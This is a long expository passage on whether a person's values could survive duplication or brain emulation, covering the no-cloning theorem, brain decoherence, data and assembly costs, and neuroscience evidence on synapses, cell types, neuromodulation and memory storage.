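Measuring the photon and then building copies to match doesn't help. A single measurement gives only a little information about a quantum state and destroys the rest, according to the 2013 review *Quantum Cloning Machines and the Applications*.

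Physicists have a second reason to believe the theorem, which Ortigoso (2017), in *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, recounts in his history of it. The 1982 proofs were replies to Nick Herbert, who had proposed a way to send messages faster than light. Take two electrons with linked spins, and let Alice measure hers along one of two directions, *x* or *z*. Bob, far away, makes many copies of his electron and measures them all along *x*. If Alice chose *x*, Bob's results all agree, and if she chose *z*, they split evenly. Bob would know her choice at once, whatever the distance. Asher Peres, who refereed Herbert's paper, was sure that it was wrong and recommended publishing it anyway, in the hope that someone would be provoked into finding the mistake. (James Park had already proved the theorem in 1970, in a paper that hardly anyone cited.)

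### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to copying an *unknown* state with a machine that must work for *every* state. Ortigoso quotes Wootters and Zurek's remark that a device designed for one particular state can reproduce that state. A machine can also copy any set of states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty, such as V and H on their own. Letters on a page and the ones and zeros in a computer can be told apart in this way, so photocopiers and hard drives don't violate the theorem.

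Living cells copy DNA all the time. *Biologic* points out that a DNA molecule and its copy are in different quantum states, and that we see them as identical because of how we filter our observations. A geneticist, for example, compares their sequences of letters and ignores their other differences.

Physics also allows approximate copying. According to *Developments in entanglement theory and applications to relevant physical systems* (2007), the no-cloning theorem rules out only a fidelity of exactly 1. For a single two-state particle in a completely unknown state, the best possible machine makes two copies, each with a fidelity of 5/6. When independent particles are copied one at a time, their fidelities multiply, so for a hundred particles the overall fidelity is (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 million. So if a person's values did depend on the exact quantum state of many particles, approximate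 cloning wouldn't copy those values faithfully.

The theorem limits what a laboratory can make from a doctor whose state it doesn't know, but it doesn't rule out two matching doctors existing, so the existence proof still holds.

### Teleportation

Quantum teleportation seems to offer a way out, since it transfers an unknown state perfectly from one particle to another. The procedure has four steps:

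1. The sender and the receiver each take one particle of an entangled pair, meaning two particles that have a joint state but no separate states of their own.
2. The sender measures the unknown particle together with her half of the pair. There are four possible results, and each is equally likely whatever the unknown state was.
3. She sends the result to the receiver as two ordinary bits.
4. The receiver carries out whichever of four fixed operations the bits call for, and his particle is now in the unknown state.

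The sender's measurement in step 2 erases the state from the original particle. The two bits don't record the state either, because the probabilities of the four results don't depend on it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, also stresses that teleportation destroys the original. A teleporter could move the doctor from her clinic to the presidential palace, but the clinic would then have no doctor, so it wouldn't help someone who wants a second agent with her values.

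Moravec's matter transmitter instead sent a list of atoms, which anyone could use to build more than one copy. The list could describe the doctor only at a level of detail that the no-cloning theorem allows to be copied, so a copy might not keep her values if they depend on finer detail.

### How long a superposition lasts in a brain

Tegmark (1999) tried to answer this with a calculation in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*. Decoherence is the loss of a superposition through contact with the surroundings. When a neuron fires, roughly a million sodium ions pass through its membrane, which is about 10 nanometres thick. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, all those ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell.

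Water molecules and other ions constantly hit a neuron's ions. A molecule that bounces off an ion leaves on a path that depends on where the ion was, so a single collision destroys the superposition, just as measuring the ion's position would. If *N* ions each undergo Λ collisions a second, the superposition lasts about 1/(*N*Λ) seconds. Tegmark calculated 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron. Firing takes about a thousandth of a second, and speech and thought take a hundredth of a second or more. Even if the neuron moved only one ion, the superposition would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

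Tegmark was arguing against the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks human understanding involves something that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this something occurs in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions, which last until an effect of gravity makes them collapse, and these collapses contribute to thought. Tegmark estimated that superpositions in microtubules would last 10⁻¹³ seconds, again far too short to matter.

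Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed a kink travelling along the tube, whereas the theory is about the shapes of individual proteins. The two versions of a protein in superposition would be about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, about ten million times closer than Tegmark had assumed. They also pointed out that his formula makes superpositions last longer in warmer surroundings, the opposite of what experiments find. They calculated that superpositions last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or up to a tenth of a second if gel around the tubes keeps the nearby water orderly. A third calculation, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, gives 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on how the electrical forces are modelled.

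Estimates for microtubules differ by a factor of up to 10¹⁵, which is a reason to doubt all the models behind them. Both camps agree, though, that superpositions of a neuron firing and not firing are unlikely, and Hagan and colleagues say their theory doesn't need them. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical review by physicists, judged large-scale quantum coherence in the brain "very implausible".

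### What if Penrose and Hameroff are right?

Their theory, if true, would do little to rule out duplicating a person. It says the superpositions collapse within about a second, and many of them sooner. The doctor has been patient with confused people for thirty years, so her patience must depend on something that outlasts those collapses, such as the arrangement of her cells and proteins. The no-cloning theorem doesn't stop anyone from copying that arrangement. A duplicate would also have its own microtubules, in which collapses could continue to occur.

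Penrose's view is a stronger objection to emulating a person on a computer than to copying one atom by atom. If he is right that some part of human judgement is beyond any ordinary computer, a program can't reproduce it, however good the scan.

Tegmark gives a further reason to doubt that quantum information could stay hidden in the brain and still affect what a person does. Such information has to interact with the neurons that move the person's muscles, and he argues that this contact would immediately destroy its coherence. Gidney (2016) argues that even if a brain did compute with quantum states, a copier who controlled its surroundings might learn those states bit by bit from their effects. This would fail, he adds, if the brain kept taking in new unknown states or were entangled with something outside it, such as another brain. The no-cloning theorem therefore isn't enough by itself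 to show that people can't be copied.

### Aaronson's test

Quantum events can still affect behaviour by chance, even without any lasting superposition. Tegmark summarizes an argument by Henry Stapp that the pattern of activity a brain settles into depends on a few synapses, which in turn depend on the positions of a small number of calcium atoms.

This kind of chance doesn't prevent a faithful copy, because the rule for the doctor's actions already includes a term for it, *r*ₜ. The copy's chance events only need to follow the same statistics as hers.

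Aaronson asks whether the odds themselves could be unknown for some quantum states that reach the brain, unlike the odds of a fair coin toss. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases in which nobody can justify any particular odds. These quantum states might be such a case, perhaps because they date back to the early universe and nothing has disturbed them since. If they influenced the doctor's choices, a laboratory couldn't read them, and it couldn't replace them with a random-number generator because it wouldn't know which odds to use.

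Whether a brain can be copied then depends on what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". This is a level of description that meets three conditions:

- It records everything that matters to memory and thought.
- What happens at that level works like an ordinary digital computation.
- Anything below that level affects it only as random noise with known odds.

Computers have such a layer because engineers designed them with one. Bradbury (2000) observes in a mailing-list post, *Identical Copies*, that two processors of the same model differ atom by atom in their transistors and impurities, yet run the same programs identically. The differences appear only when the processors are overheated or run too fast. Nobody designed such a layer into the brain, and Aaronson treats whether the brain has one as an open scientific question.

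A weaker condition may be enough for copying a person's values. Suppose a stray photon from the early universe determined whether the doctor had soup or salad. The laboratory would still have copied her kindness, even though it failed to copy her lunch order. If a stray photon could determine whether she lied to a dying patient, we wouldn't have called her honest in the first place. A photon could still change her values indirectly, by tipping a close decision that led her into a different life, but the original faces the same risk every day.

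Kent also mentions the possibility that human identity can't be copied, just as unknown quantum states can't be, and perhaps for that reason. That would matter a great deal to someone who hoped to survive as a copy, but it wouldn't affect the alignment argument.

### How much there is to record

A record of every atom in a human brain would have to cover about 1.5 × 10²⁶ atoms. A brain weighs about 1.5 kg and is mostly water, so we can estimate the number by treating it all as water. Water weighs 18 grams per mole, and a mole is 6 × 10²³ molecules, so the brain has about 5 × 10²⁵ molecules of three atoms each. The same calculation for a 70 kg body gives 7 × 10²⁷ atoms.

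Seven bits can name any element, since 2⁷ is 128 and the periodic table has 118. For position, a precision of 0.03 nanometres seems reasonable. It is less than the length of a chemical bond, and Tegmark calculates that a collision with a water molecule fixes an ion's position to about that precision. If the brain were a ball, it would be 13.4 cm across, or about 4.5 billion steps of 0.03 nanometres. Numbering the steps takes 33 bits in each direction, or 99 bits for all three. Adding the element makes 106 bits per atom and 1.6 × 10²⁸ bits for the brain. A body two metres long needs 36 bits in each direction, for a total of about 8 × 10²⁹ bits.

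Giving each atom's position relative to the previous atom on the list, usually a fraction of a nanometre away, would take about 15 bits instead of 99. Short codes for the most common elements would bring the average needed to identify an element below 2 bits. The list for a brain would still take more than 10²⁷ bits.

We can check the length of the clerk's list against the entropy of water, which is known from heat measurements. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can see from outside. For liquid water at room temperature it is about 12 bits per molecule, or 6 × 10²⁶ bits for a brain's weight of water, so the clerk's list is about four times as long as it needs to be.

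People often quote a far larger number, the Bekenstein bound. This is the most information that any object of a given size and energy can contain:

*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2).

Here *R* is the object's radius, *E* its energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *c* the speed of light. For a ball of 1.5 kg with a radius of 6.7 cm, the limit is 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, which Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound* describes as the maximum needed to recreate a human brain perfectly. A black hole would reach this limit, but a brain at body temperature is far below it. The bound shows that a complete description of a brain is finite, but not that anyone could read it out of a living person.

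By comparison, a list of the brain's synapses would take about one petabyte. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition gives 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Identifying one of those neurons takes 37 bits. If the list goes through the neurons in order, each synapse's entry needs only the neuron it leads to, plus perhaps 8 bits for its strength, which allows 256 levels. At 45 bits each, 170 trillion synapses take about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits.

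Other people's assumptions change this by a factor of about a hundred. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* reports counts of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, with a few bits each, and warns that the brain is too redundant and too poorly understood for us to infer much about memory from hardware counts. *The Storage Capacity of Neural Systems* (2014) allows 1,000 bits per synapse and describes even that as a loose lower bound.

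| What the record contains | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every synapse's target and strength | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Every synapse, at 1,000 bits each | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| The exact state of a brain's weight of water | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| The element and position of every atom in a brain | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| The element and position of every atom in a body | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| The Bekenstein bound for a brain | 2.6 × 10⁴² |

The plain list of the brain's atoms is about two trillion times as long as the list of its synapses. If engineers could store one bit on each atom of carbon, the synapse list would fit in a speck about 0.04 millimetres across, barely visible to the naked eye. The list of the brain's atoms would need a block of about 320 kg, and the list for the whole body would need 16 tonnes.

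### How fast the assembler would have to work

To finish a brain in a year, or about 32 million seconds, an assembler would have to place 5 × 10¹⁸ atoms every second. A whole body would require 2 × 10²⁰ atoms per second. If each robot arm placed a million atoms a second, the brain would require five trillion arms and the body more than 200 trillion.

The speed itself is plausible. A pregnancy produces a 3.5 kg baby in about 38 weeks, or 1.5 × 10¹⁹ atoms a second, three times the rate for the brain. This is possible because trillions of cells work at once, most of the atoms arrive as water that flows into place undirected, and no particular molecule has to end up in a particular spot.

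An assembler working from a list has to put every atom in its place and then check the result. If it misplaced one atom in a billion, the brain would contain 1.5 × 10¹⁷ mistakes. Bradbury expects that taking apart a large collection of atoms and rebuilding it identically would require vast resources, mainly because of this error correction. The work would also have to be done cold, because at body temperature the first atoms would drift out of place long before the last ones were added.

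Copying a person atom by atom wouldn't break any law of physics, but it would take far more resources than any existing industry has, so a plan that depends on it isn't realistic.

### The reply from heat

Even a perfect copy would stop matching the list of atom positions almost as soon as it was switched on. At body temperature, a water molecule moves at several hundred metres a second between collisions, so it covers 0.03 nanometres, the precision of the list, in less than 10⁻¹³ seconds. Within a millisecond, it typically ends up about two micrometres from where it started, which is farther than the width of most synapses.

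The exact positions of a person's atoms can't be what matters in a copy, because they change constantly in the original. Between one heartbeat and the next, a doctor's atoms pass through trillions of arrangements, and a laboratory that required exact positions would reject each one as a bad copy of the one before. Yet she is no less kind at the end of it. If her values depended on exactly where her atoms were, she couldn't keep them for as long as it takes to greet a patient. An assembler that put every atom in its exact place would be meeting a standard that her own body never meets.

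Bradbury reached a similar conclusion in 2000. He wrote that within milliseconds of the copying, diffusion and radiation have changed both people, so neither is the original in the atomic sense. He compared the task to copying the Empire State Building, which is much easier than accurately copying a grain of sand from the street outside.

The reply is convincing, but only for the kinds of change that heat causes. Heat moves water and dissolved salts around while leaving most of the brain's large structures in place. It doesn't disconnect an axon from one neuron and connect it to another, or halve the number of receptors at every synapse. A copying machine might make either mistake, and each could involve far fewer atoms than heat moves in a second. A copier can safely ignore details that a healthy brain constantly scrambles, but the argument doesn't show that it can ignore any others.

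### What is left of the objection

Physics rules out a machine that can make an exact copy of any object. In the late 1960s or so, Stephen Wiesner devised a banknote containing particles in secret quantum states, which a forger can't duplicate without spoiling them. A universal copying machine would have to copy this banknote, and it couldn't. Nobody has found a reason to think that a person's values depend on secret quantum states like these. Physics does allow a machine that copies only atoms and their positions, but it would require hopelessly impractical amounts of resources.

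The existence proof never depended on either machine. The practical plan can also do without them, provided its supporters change premise 3. They originally assumed a copy with the same complete physical state *s* as the person. They could instead use a coarser description, *c*(*s*), which leaves out the exact positions of water molecules and perhaps a great deal more. The copy then has the person's values if the description satisfies this condition:

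if *c*(*s*) = *c*(*s*′), then V(*s*) = V(*s*′).

In words, any two brains with the same coarse description must have the same values, however much they differ in what it leaves out. This followed from premise 2 alone for the complete state, but for a coarser description it is a claim about biology and could be false. Heat gives us good reason to believe that some description far shorter than a list of atoms will do, but we can't infer from it whether a petabyte of synapse data is enough.

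## What in the brain has to be captured

A record of the brain's synapses would be enough to copy the doctor's kindness only if every detail it leaves out either makes no difference to her values or can be filled in from general knowledge of brains. The exact position of a water molecule, for example, makes no difference. The amount of some protein in her neurons may matter, but if all neurons of one type carry about the same amount, engineers could measure it in somebody else's brain.

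Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap left open how detailed an emulation has to be. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call this a central question that is still unresolved, and think only experiments can answer it. They define separate scales for wiring, cell types and neuromodulation, since a model can have perfect wiring and still treat every neuron as identical. They leave questions about personality aside, so their report doesn't directly address which details a person's values depend on.

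Most detailed brain maps come from electron microscopes, which show the shapes of cells very well but little of their chemistry.

| Level | What a record of it would contain | How much an electron microscope shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Most of it |
| Synaptic strength | How strongly each synapse acts | The synapse's size, a rough guide |
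| Cell type | Which chemicals a neuron releases and how readily it fires | The cell's shape |
| Receptors and neuromodulators | Which chemicals each neuron responds to | Very little |
| Glia | The brain's cells other than neurons | Their shape and position |
| Electrical activity | Which neurons are firing at the moment of the scan | Nothing |
| Molecular states | Chemical marks on the proteins and DNA inside cells | Nothing |

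The research roadmap *Biostasis* describes another dispute, about whether a model must have the same kind of physical interactions as the brain to have experiences. The copying argument is about what a copy would choose, so it does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

### Wiring

Wiring determines which neurons can affect which others, and nobody proposes to leave it out. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models built from the fruit fly's wiring diagram, or connectome, have predicted how its neurons respond and which circuits drive feeding and grooming, even though the models treat neurons very simply.

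But every fly feeds and grooms. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) point out in *What are memories made of?* that such behaviour is instinct, and that an individual's long-term memories are a harder test. An individual's values are a harder test for the same reason. A model could reproduce what all doctors have in common, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, and miss whatever gives a particular doctor patience with confused people.

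A copy probably doesn't need every connection between neurons. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole dendrites off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses. Each of these neurons responds best to lines at a particular angle, and losing the dendrites didn't significantly change that angle.

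Healthy brains also replace their connections. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on the dendrites. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* gives spine turnover rates in rodents of up to 15% a day in sensory cortex and 5% in motor cortex. If every spine were equally likely to disappear, a loss of 15% a day would remove half of them in a little over four days. But larger synapses last longer than smaller ones, so some connections survive far longer.

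Synapse turnover is good evidence that a copy can lack some of the original's synapses, but it doesn't show which ones can be left out. A brain that sheds mostly small synapses may be keeping the ones that matter, whereas a scanner that missed 15% of all synapses at random would miss large ones too.

### Synapse size and strength

A wiring diagram without synaptic strengths doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the neurons it connects to. Engineers would like to infer each synapse's strength from its size, which is visible under a microscope. Holler and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, found that this is largely possible. In slices of mouse cortex, strength increased linearly with size.

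*Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019) gives an earlier account of this work. The researchers made one neuron fire, measured the voltage change in a second, and stained both cells to find the synapses between them under the microscope. They recorded 59 connected pairs, but only 10 pairs, with 16 synapses, were good enough for comparing size with strength. The average response in these pairs ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 millivolts and had a correlation of 0.73 with the total area of each pair's synapses.

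Squaring the correlation of 0.73 gives 0.53, so size accounted for about half of the variation in strength. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only ten pairs, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about 0.2 to 0.9. The ten usable pairs also had stronger connections on average than the others, so the result is less informative about weak synapses.

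Another connection in the thesis ran from an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one, a cell that makes others less likely to fire, and it was much stronger than its size would predict. A single case may be a fluke. But if it is typical, engineers who used one rule to convert size to strength across the whole brain would make every connection of this kind too weak. These errors wouldn't average out, because they would all be in the same direction.

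How precisely would someone copying a brain need to know the strength of each synapse? Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment to find out how precisely the brain sets the size of a synapse. Sometimes one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have received the same signals, and the same receiving neuron has fired, so the two should be the same size if experience sets the size of a synapse.

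Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, measuring 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre. It contained 287 complete spines and 10 matching pairs, to which they added seven pairs from two other animals. The largest spine in the block had about 60 times the volume of the smallest, but the spread within a matching pair was typically only 8% of the pair's average volume. When one axon contacted spines on two different dendrites, the spread between those spines was 39%.

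About 26 sizes fit into that range if each is some 17% larger than the one below, a step just large enough for an observer to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, a later paper, gives lower estimates of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several populations and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in rat hippocampus. The difference comes mainly from the method of calculation. The petabyte estimate allows 8 bits for each synapse's strength, which is more than enough under either method.

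These results also suggest how accurate a scan needs to be. If two synapses with the same history differ in size by 8%, random copying errors of a few per cent are within the brain's ordinary variation. But Bartol and colleagues measured only size. If size explains only half of the variation in strength, an engineer could know a synapse's size to within 1% and still be badly wrong about its strength.

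### Cell types and a rhythm with many solutions

Two neurons can receive the same input and respond differently because their membranes contain different ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through. A connectome doesn't show these channels, so its users have to guess them from the type of cell. They often also have to guess whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and some neurons release more than one transmitter.

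Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested how exact such numbers have to be. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric network, a circuit that drives rhythmic stomach contractions in crabs and lobsters. Each version had its own combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties, and very different combinations produced virtually the same rhythm.

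A copy might therefore work without matching every number in the original, but its numbers would still have to produce the right behavior in combination. In a much simpler case, a rhythm might depend only on *xy*, the strength of a synapse times the excitability of a cell, and the animal might need a product of 12. One healthy animal could have *x* = 2 and *y* = 6, and another *x* = 6 and *y* = 2. A copy based on the average of the two would have *x* = 4 and *y* = 4, which gives a product of 16 and the wrong rhythm.

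Engineers would fill gaps in a scan with averages. If they measured *x* in the doctor's brain but took *y* from a table of typical human neurons, the result could be worse than using a complete set of values from either her or someone else.

The example also shows how a copy could pass a test and fail later. The two healthy animals have the same rhythm, but if a drug adds 1 to *x*, the first animal's product rises to 18 and the second's to 14. Similarly, a copy with the wrong numbers could behave exactly like the doctor in her clinic but differently from her in the palace, where a perfect duplicate would still match her.

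A follow-up study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, started from 100 models with different conductances but similar rhythms. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels. A connectome would therefore be most informative about the synaptic conductances, which matter less here. This result may not apply to human judgement, which involves vastly more cells, so errors in single cells have more chance to cancel out.

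### Signals outside the wiring

Neuromodulators can drift through the fluid between cells and act on neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best animal for measuring how much this matters, because it has only about 300 neurons and its connectome has been fully mapped.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms so that light could switch on a chosen neuron while a fluorescent protein showed which others became active. They held each worm still and stimulated a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded to the first consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

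They then simulated the same stimulations, using the connectome for the strength of each connection and gene activity data to work out whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more. But across all pairs, the simulation's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time (*R*² was below zero).

Randi and colleagues next fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to their measurements, without adding any new connections. The predictions improved but still matched the measurements poorly. They also tested 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing certain signalling chemicals outside synapses. A smaller share of these worms' neurons responded to one another, and the wiring predicted their signals better than it did for ordinary worms, but still not well.

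The mutants show that signals outside synapses account for part of the mismatch. Some of the rest may come from the experiment or the simulation. The engineered worms were less active than normal ones, their responses varied from trial to trial, and the simulation relied on standard assumptions about how fast signals travel. So the atlas is strong evidence that today's models can't predict a worm's signals from its wiring, but weaker evidence that wiring plus a good knowledge of the cells wouldn't be enough.

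More recent models do better when their task is smaller. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. The model reproduces their activity, and its builders stimulated its neurons one at a time to compare the results with the atlas. But a data-driven model uses measurements from the living animal in addition to its wiring. Much of this work, including the simulations in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026), still leaves out signals outside synapses.

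Mammals have the same molecular machinery for these signals, so a human emulation would probably need it too. Engineers would have to record which receptors each neuron carries, because receptors determine how the neuron responds to dopamine or serotonin, and drugs that act on them can change a person's conduct. Engineers might not need to record how much dopamine was present at the moment of the scan, since the level rises and falls during the day without people losing their values.

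### Glia

Glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons, supply neurons with energy and clear away used neurotransmitter. Some also wrap axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes signals travel faster. A copy that ignored myelin would have signals arriving at the wrong times. Engineers could probably work out the right delays from the shape of the myelin, which an electron microscope shows, without modelling the glia themselves.

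Bartol and colleagues found a little evidence for leaving glia out. The spines they measured had the same range of sizes whether a glial cell wrapped around them, touched them or was some distance away. But a glial cell could change how a synapse works without changing its size. Researchers also think the brain might store memories in changes to myelin. For now, a cautious engineer would record the location and shape of the glia, which takes little extra work when the scan already shows them.

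### What survives when the brain goes silent

To operate on the aorta, the main artery from the heart, surgeons sometimes cool the patient's whole body, usually to below 20 °C, and then stop the circulation. The cold slows the damage from the lack of blood. During this procedure, called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, the brain's electrical activity stops, and it returns when the surgeon restores the circulation and warms the patient. According to the review *Structural brain preservation*, the interruption has no major impact on long-term memory or personality, and people whose hearts stopped in the cold, such as avalanche survivors, don't necessarily lose their memories or character either.

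This is the best evidence we have about people at any level of detail, because patients go home afterwards to families who know them. If their values had depended on keeping a particular pattern of firing going, they would have seemed like different people to their families. But nobody tests a patient's honesty before and after heart surgery, and a family might attribute a slight change to the illness, so the evidence rules out a large loss of personality better than a small one.

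A copy of the doctor could therefore start with no brain activity, or with any ordinary pattern of activity, and still have her values. The copy might not remember the last few minutes before the scan, because short-term memory probably depends on the momentary state of the cells.

However, surgery under deep cooling stops only the brain's electrical activity. The patient keeps the same synapses, receptors, ion channels and glia, so the operation can't show that a wiring diagram would be enough. Experiments with frozen worms have the same limit. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* reports that worms trained before freezing still showed what they had learned after thawing, but they were frozen whole, with all their molecules. One of the paper's authors ran the study, and no independent group has repeated it.

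Engineers may also need recordings of activity to find the right settings for the model. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that recordings show how fast neurons fire and how their synapses behave, which connectivity alone doesn't. An engineer could record the doctor's brain for a month to find these settings, then delete the recordings and start the copy with no neurons firing.

### Synapses or molecules

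Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe hippocampal neurons whose spines disappear when the temperature falls and reappear in the same places when it rises. If a memory can survive this, something besides the spine must also record where it belongs.

Neuroscientists disagree about what a memory is made of. On the usual view, learning changes the connections between neurons, called synapses, and those lasting changes are the memory. On a rival view, the lasting record is inside the cell, for instance in chemical marks on its proteins or DNA, and the synapses only put it into effect. Other candidates include ion channels, myelin and the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. The brain could use several of these at once.

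Supporters of the usual view cite a series of experiments. In 2012 researchers reported that they had tagged the neurons active while an animal formed a memory, then used light to reactivate those cells, making the animal recall the event. Later experiments erased particular memories, created false ones and linked separate ones together. A prominent 2016 review claimed a "clear consensus" that memories are stored in groups of synapses.

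These experiments are stronger evidence that memories are stored in particular cells than that they are stored in a particular part of each cell. Switching on a neuron engages both its synapses and whatever is inside it, so it can't show which of them holds the memory. Researchers have also erased chosen synapses, which is a better test, but those synapses might be needed only to retrieve a memory that is stored elsewhere.

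People who doubt that synapses can store memories also point out how much synapses change. *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* notes that their sizes shift spontaneously by significant amounts, which makes it hard to see how size could preserve a childhood memory for seventy years. It also describes a reply, that the memory is in a network of connections and no single synapse has to last. A vote works in a similar way. If 600 of 1,000 people favour a proposal and a random 15% of all voters stay at home, it should still pass by about 510 to 340.

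Molecules inside cells change too, since cells constantly break down and replace their proteins. A mark on a protein would last for decades only if something copied it onto the replacement. The cell might have such a mechanism, but then a network of synapses might also have ways to repair itself.

Drugs that stop cells from making proteins disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during training or shortly afterwards, but do not affect recall if it receives them six or more days later. So the brain has to build something to store the memory, and what it builds then lasts for a while without new construction. This fits both stable synapses and a stable mark inside the cell.

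A scan of the synapses is enough for a faithful copy only if the record can be inferred from them, wherever it is stored. If a mark on a neuron's DNA keeps a synapse large, a scan of the synapse captures the mark's effect, and the copy will behave correctly at first. Over the following months, though, the copy's synapses would fluctuate with nothing to restore their size, and its values could drift in a way that the original's would not. If other marks had no effect on present synapses and mattered only in rare circumstances, an engineer who saw only the synapses wouldn't know they existed.

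Even if synapses hold everything a copy needs, someone has to show that a scan can recover it. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* explains how to recover memories from the connections in a simple mathematical network, with random noise added partly because the volume of a dendritic spine is an imperfect guide to the strength of its synapse. This would be much harder in a real brain, because nobody knows exactly what rule it uses to store memories.

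### What neuroscientists believe

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues checked the supposed consensus by surveying 312 neuroscientists. Between August and October 2024 they invited researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, of whom 33 (12%) replied, and people with abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, of whom 279 (7%) replied. These response rates were low even with gift cards worth $75 and $20, respectively. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for brain emulation were overrepresented.

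Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". But only 45.6% agreed that a specific memory could be read, even in theory, from a static snapshot of a whole brain, biomolecules included, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed to read a memory, survey respondents most often chose measurements of changing neural activity (46.5%).

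The two views are compatible. Archaeologists can be sure that a clay tablet contains writing and still be unable to read it. An emulation might not require anyone to read the memory, since a faithful model would recall it as the original brain would.

The respondents also gave probabilities for a brain preserved under ideal conditions with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals and then stores it in the cold:

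| Question | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Would it hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could someone in theory build an emulation from it, using activity recordings from other animals of the same species? | 40% |
| Could they do so with recordings from the same animal and a complete structural map? | 62% |

Answers clustered around 10% and around 75%, so the median of 41% falls between two camps and doesn't describe a typical neuroscientist. The memory specialists were less hopeful than the conference group, at 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the gap could be due to chance. The rise from 40% to 62% suggests that many respondents think individual brains differ in ways that structure doesn't show, or at least in ways that nobody will learn to read from it. The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse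 by 2065 and a human by 2125.

Most respondents thought that someone extracting a memory could ignore the atomic features of biomolecules. But a majority also said that extraction would require recording the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some cases. This seems inconsistent with the view, held by 70.5%, that memory is stored mainly in neural connections and their strengths, unless respondents think that measuring a synapse's strength requires counting its receptors. A few written comments expressed less confidence than the percentages suggest, and one called the answer "wild speculation".

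The survey covered memory in general, not values. It also didn't distinguish memory for events from memory for skills and habits. Kindness may be more like a habit, so the doctor might still sit down beside a new patient even if she had forgotten all her previous ones.

McKenzie and colleagues showed the same statement about connectivity to people who work in biostasis, the preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them. They invited 46 people and 22 responded, mostly researchers, though some perform the preservation procedures or fund the work. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer, 17 (81%) agreed. The same share said that tracing neural connections in enough samples of a brain would make them more than 95% confident that the brain still held most long-term memories and the information critical to personal identity.

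People who didn't believe this would be unlikely to work in biostasis, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are probably more optimistic than scientists in general. Kendziorra and McKenzie worked on both surveys, so the surveys are not entirely independent. Still, four practitioners said no indirect measurement of this kind could convince them. Another wanted experiments in mammals showing that brains with better-preserved connections keep more of their memories.

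## How much of the body has to be copied

A scan of the doctor's brain, even one that recorded every molecule, would leave out her heart, her glands, her gut and most of her nerves. All of these affect her brain while she sits with a patient. A duplicate includes them, because the laboratory copies her whole body. An emulation has to get the inputs these parts provide from another source or run without them.

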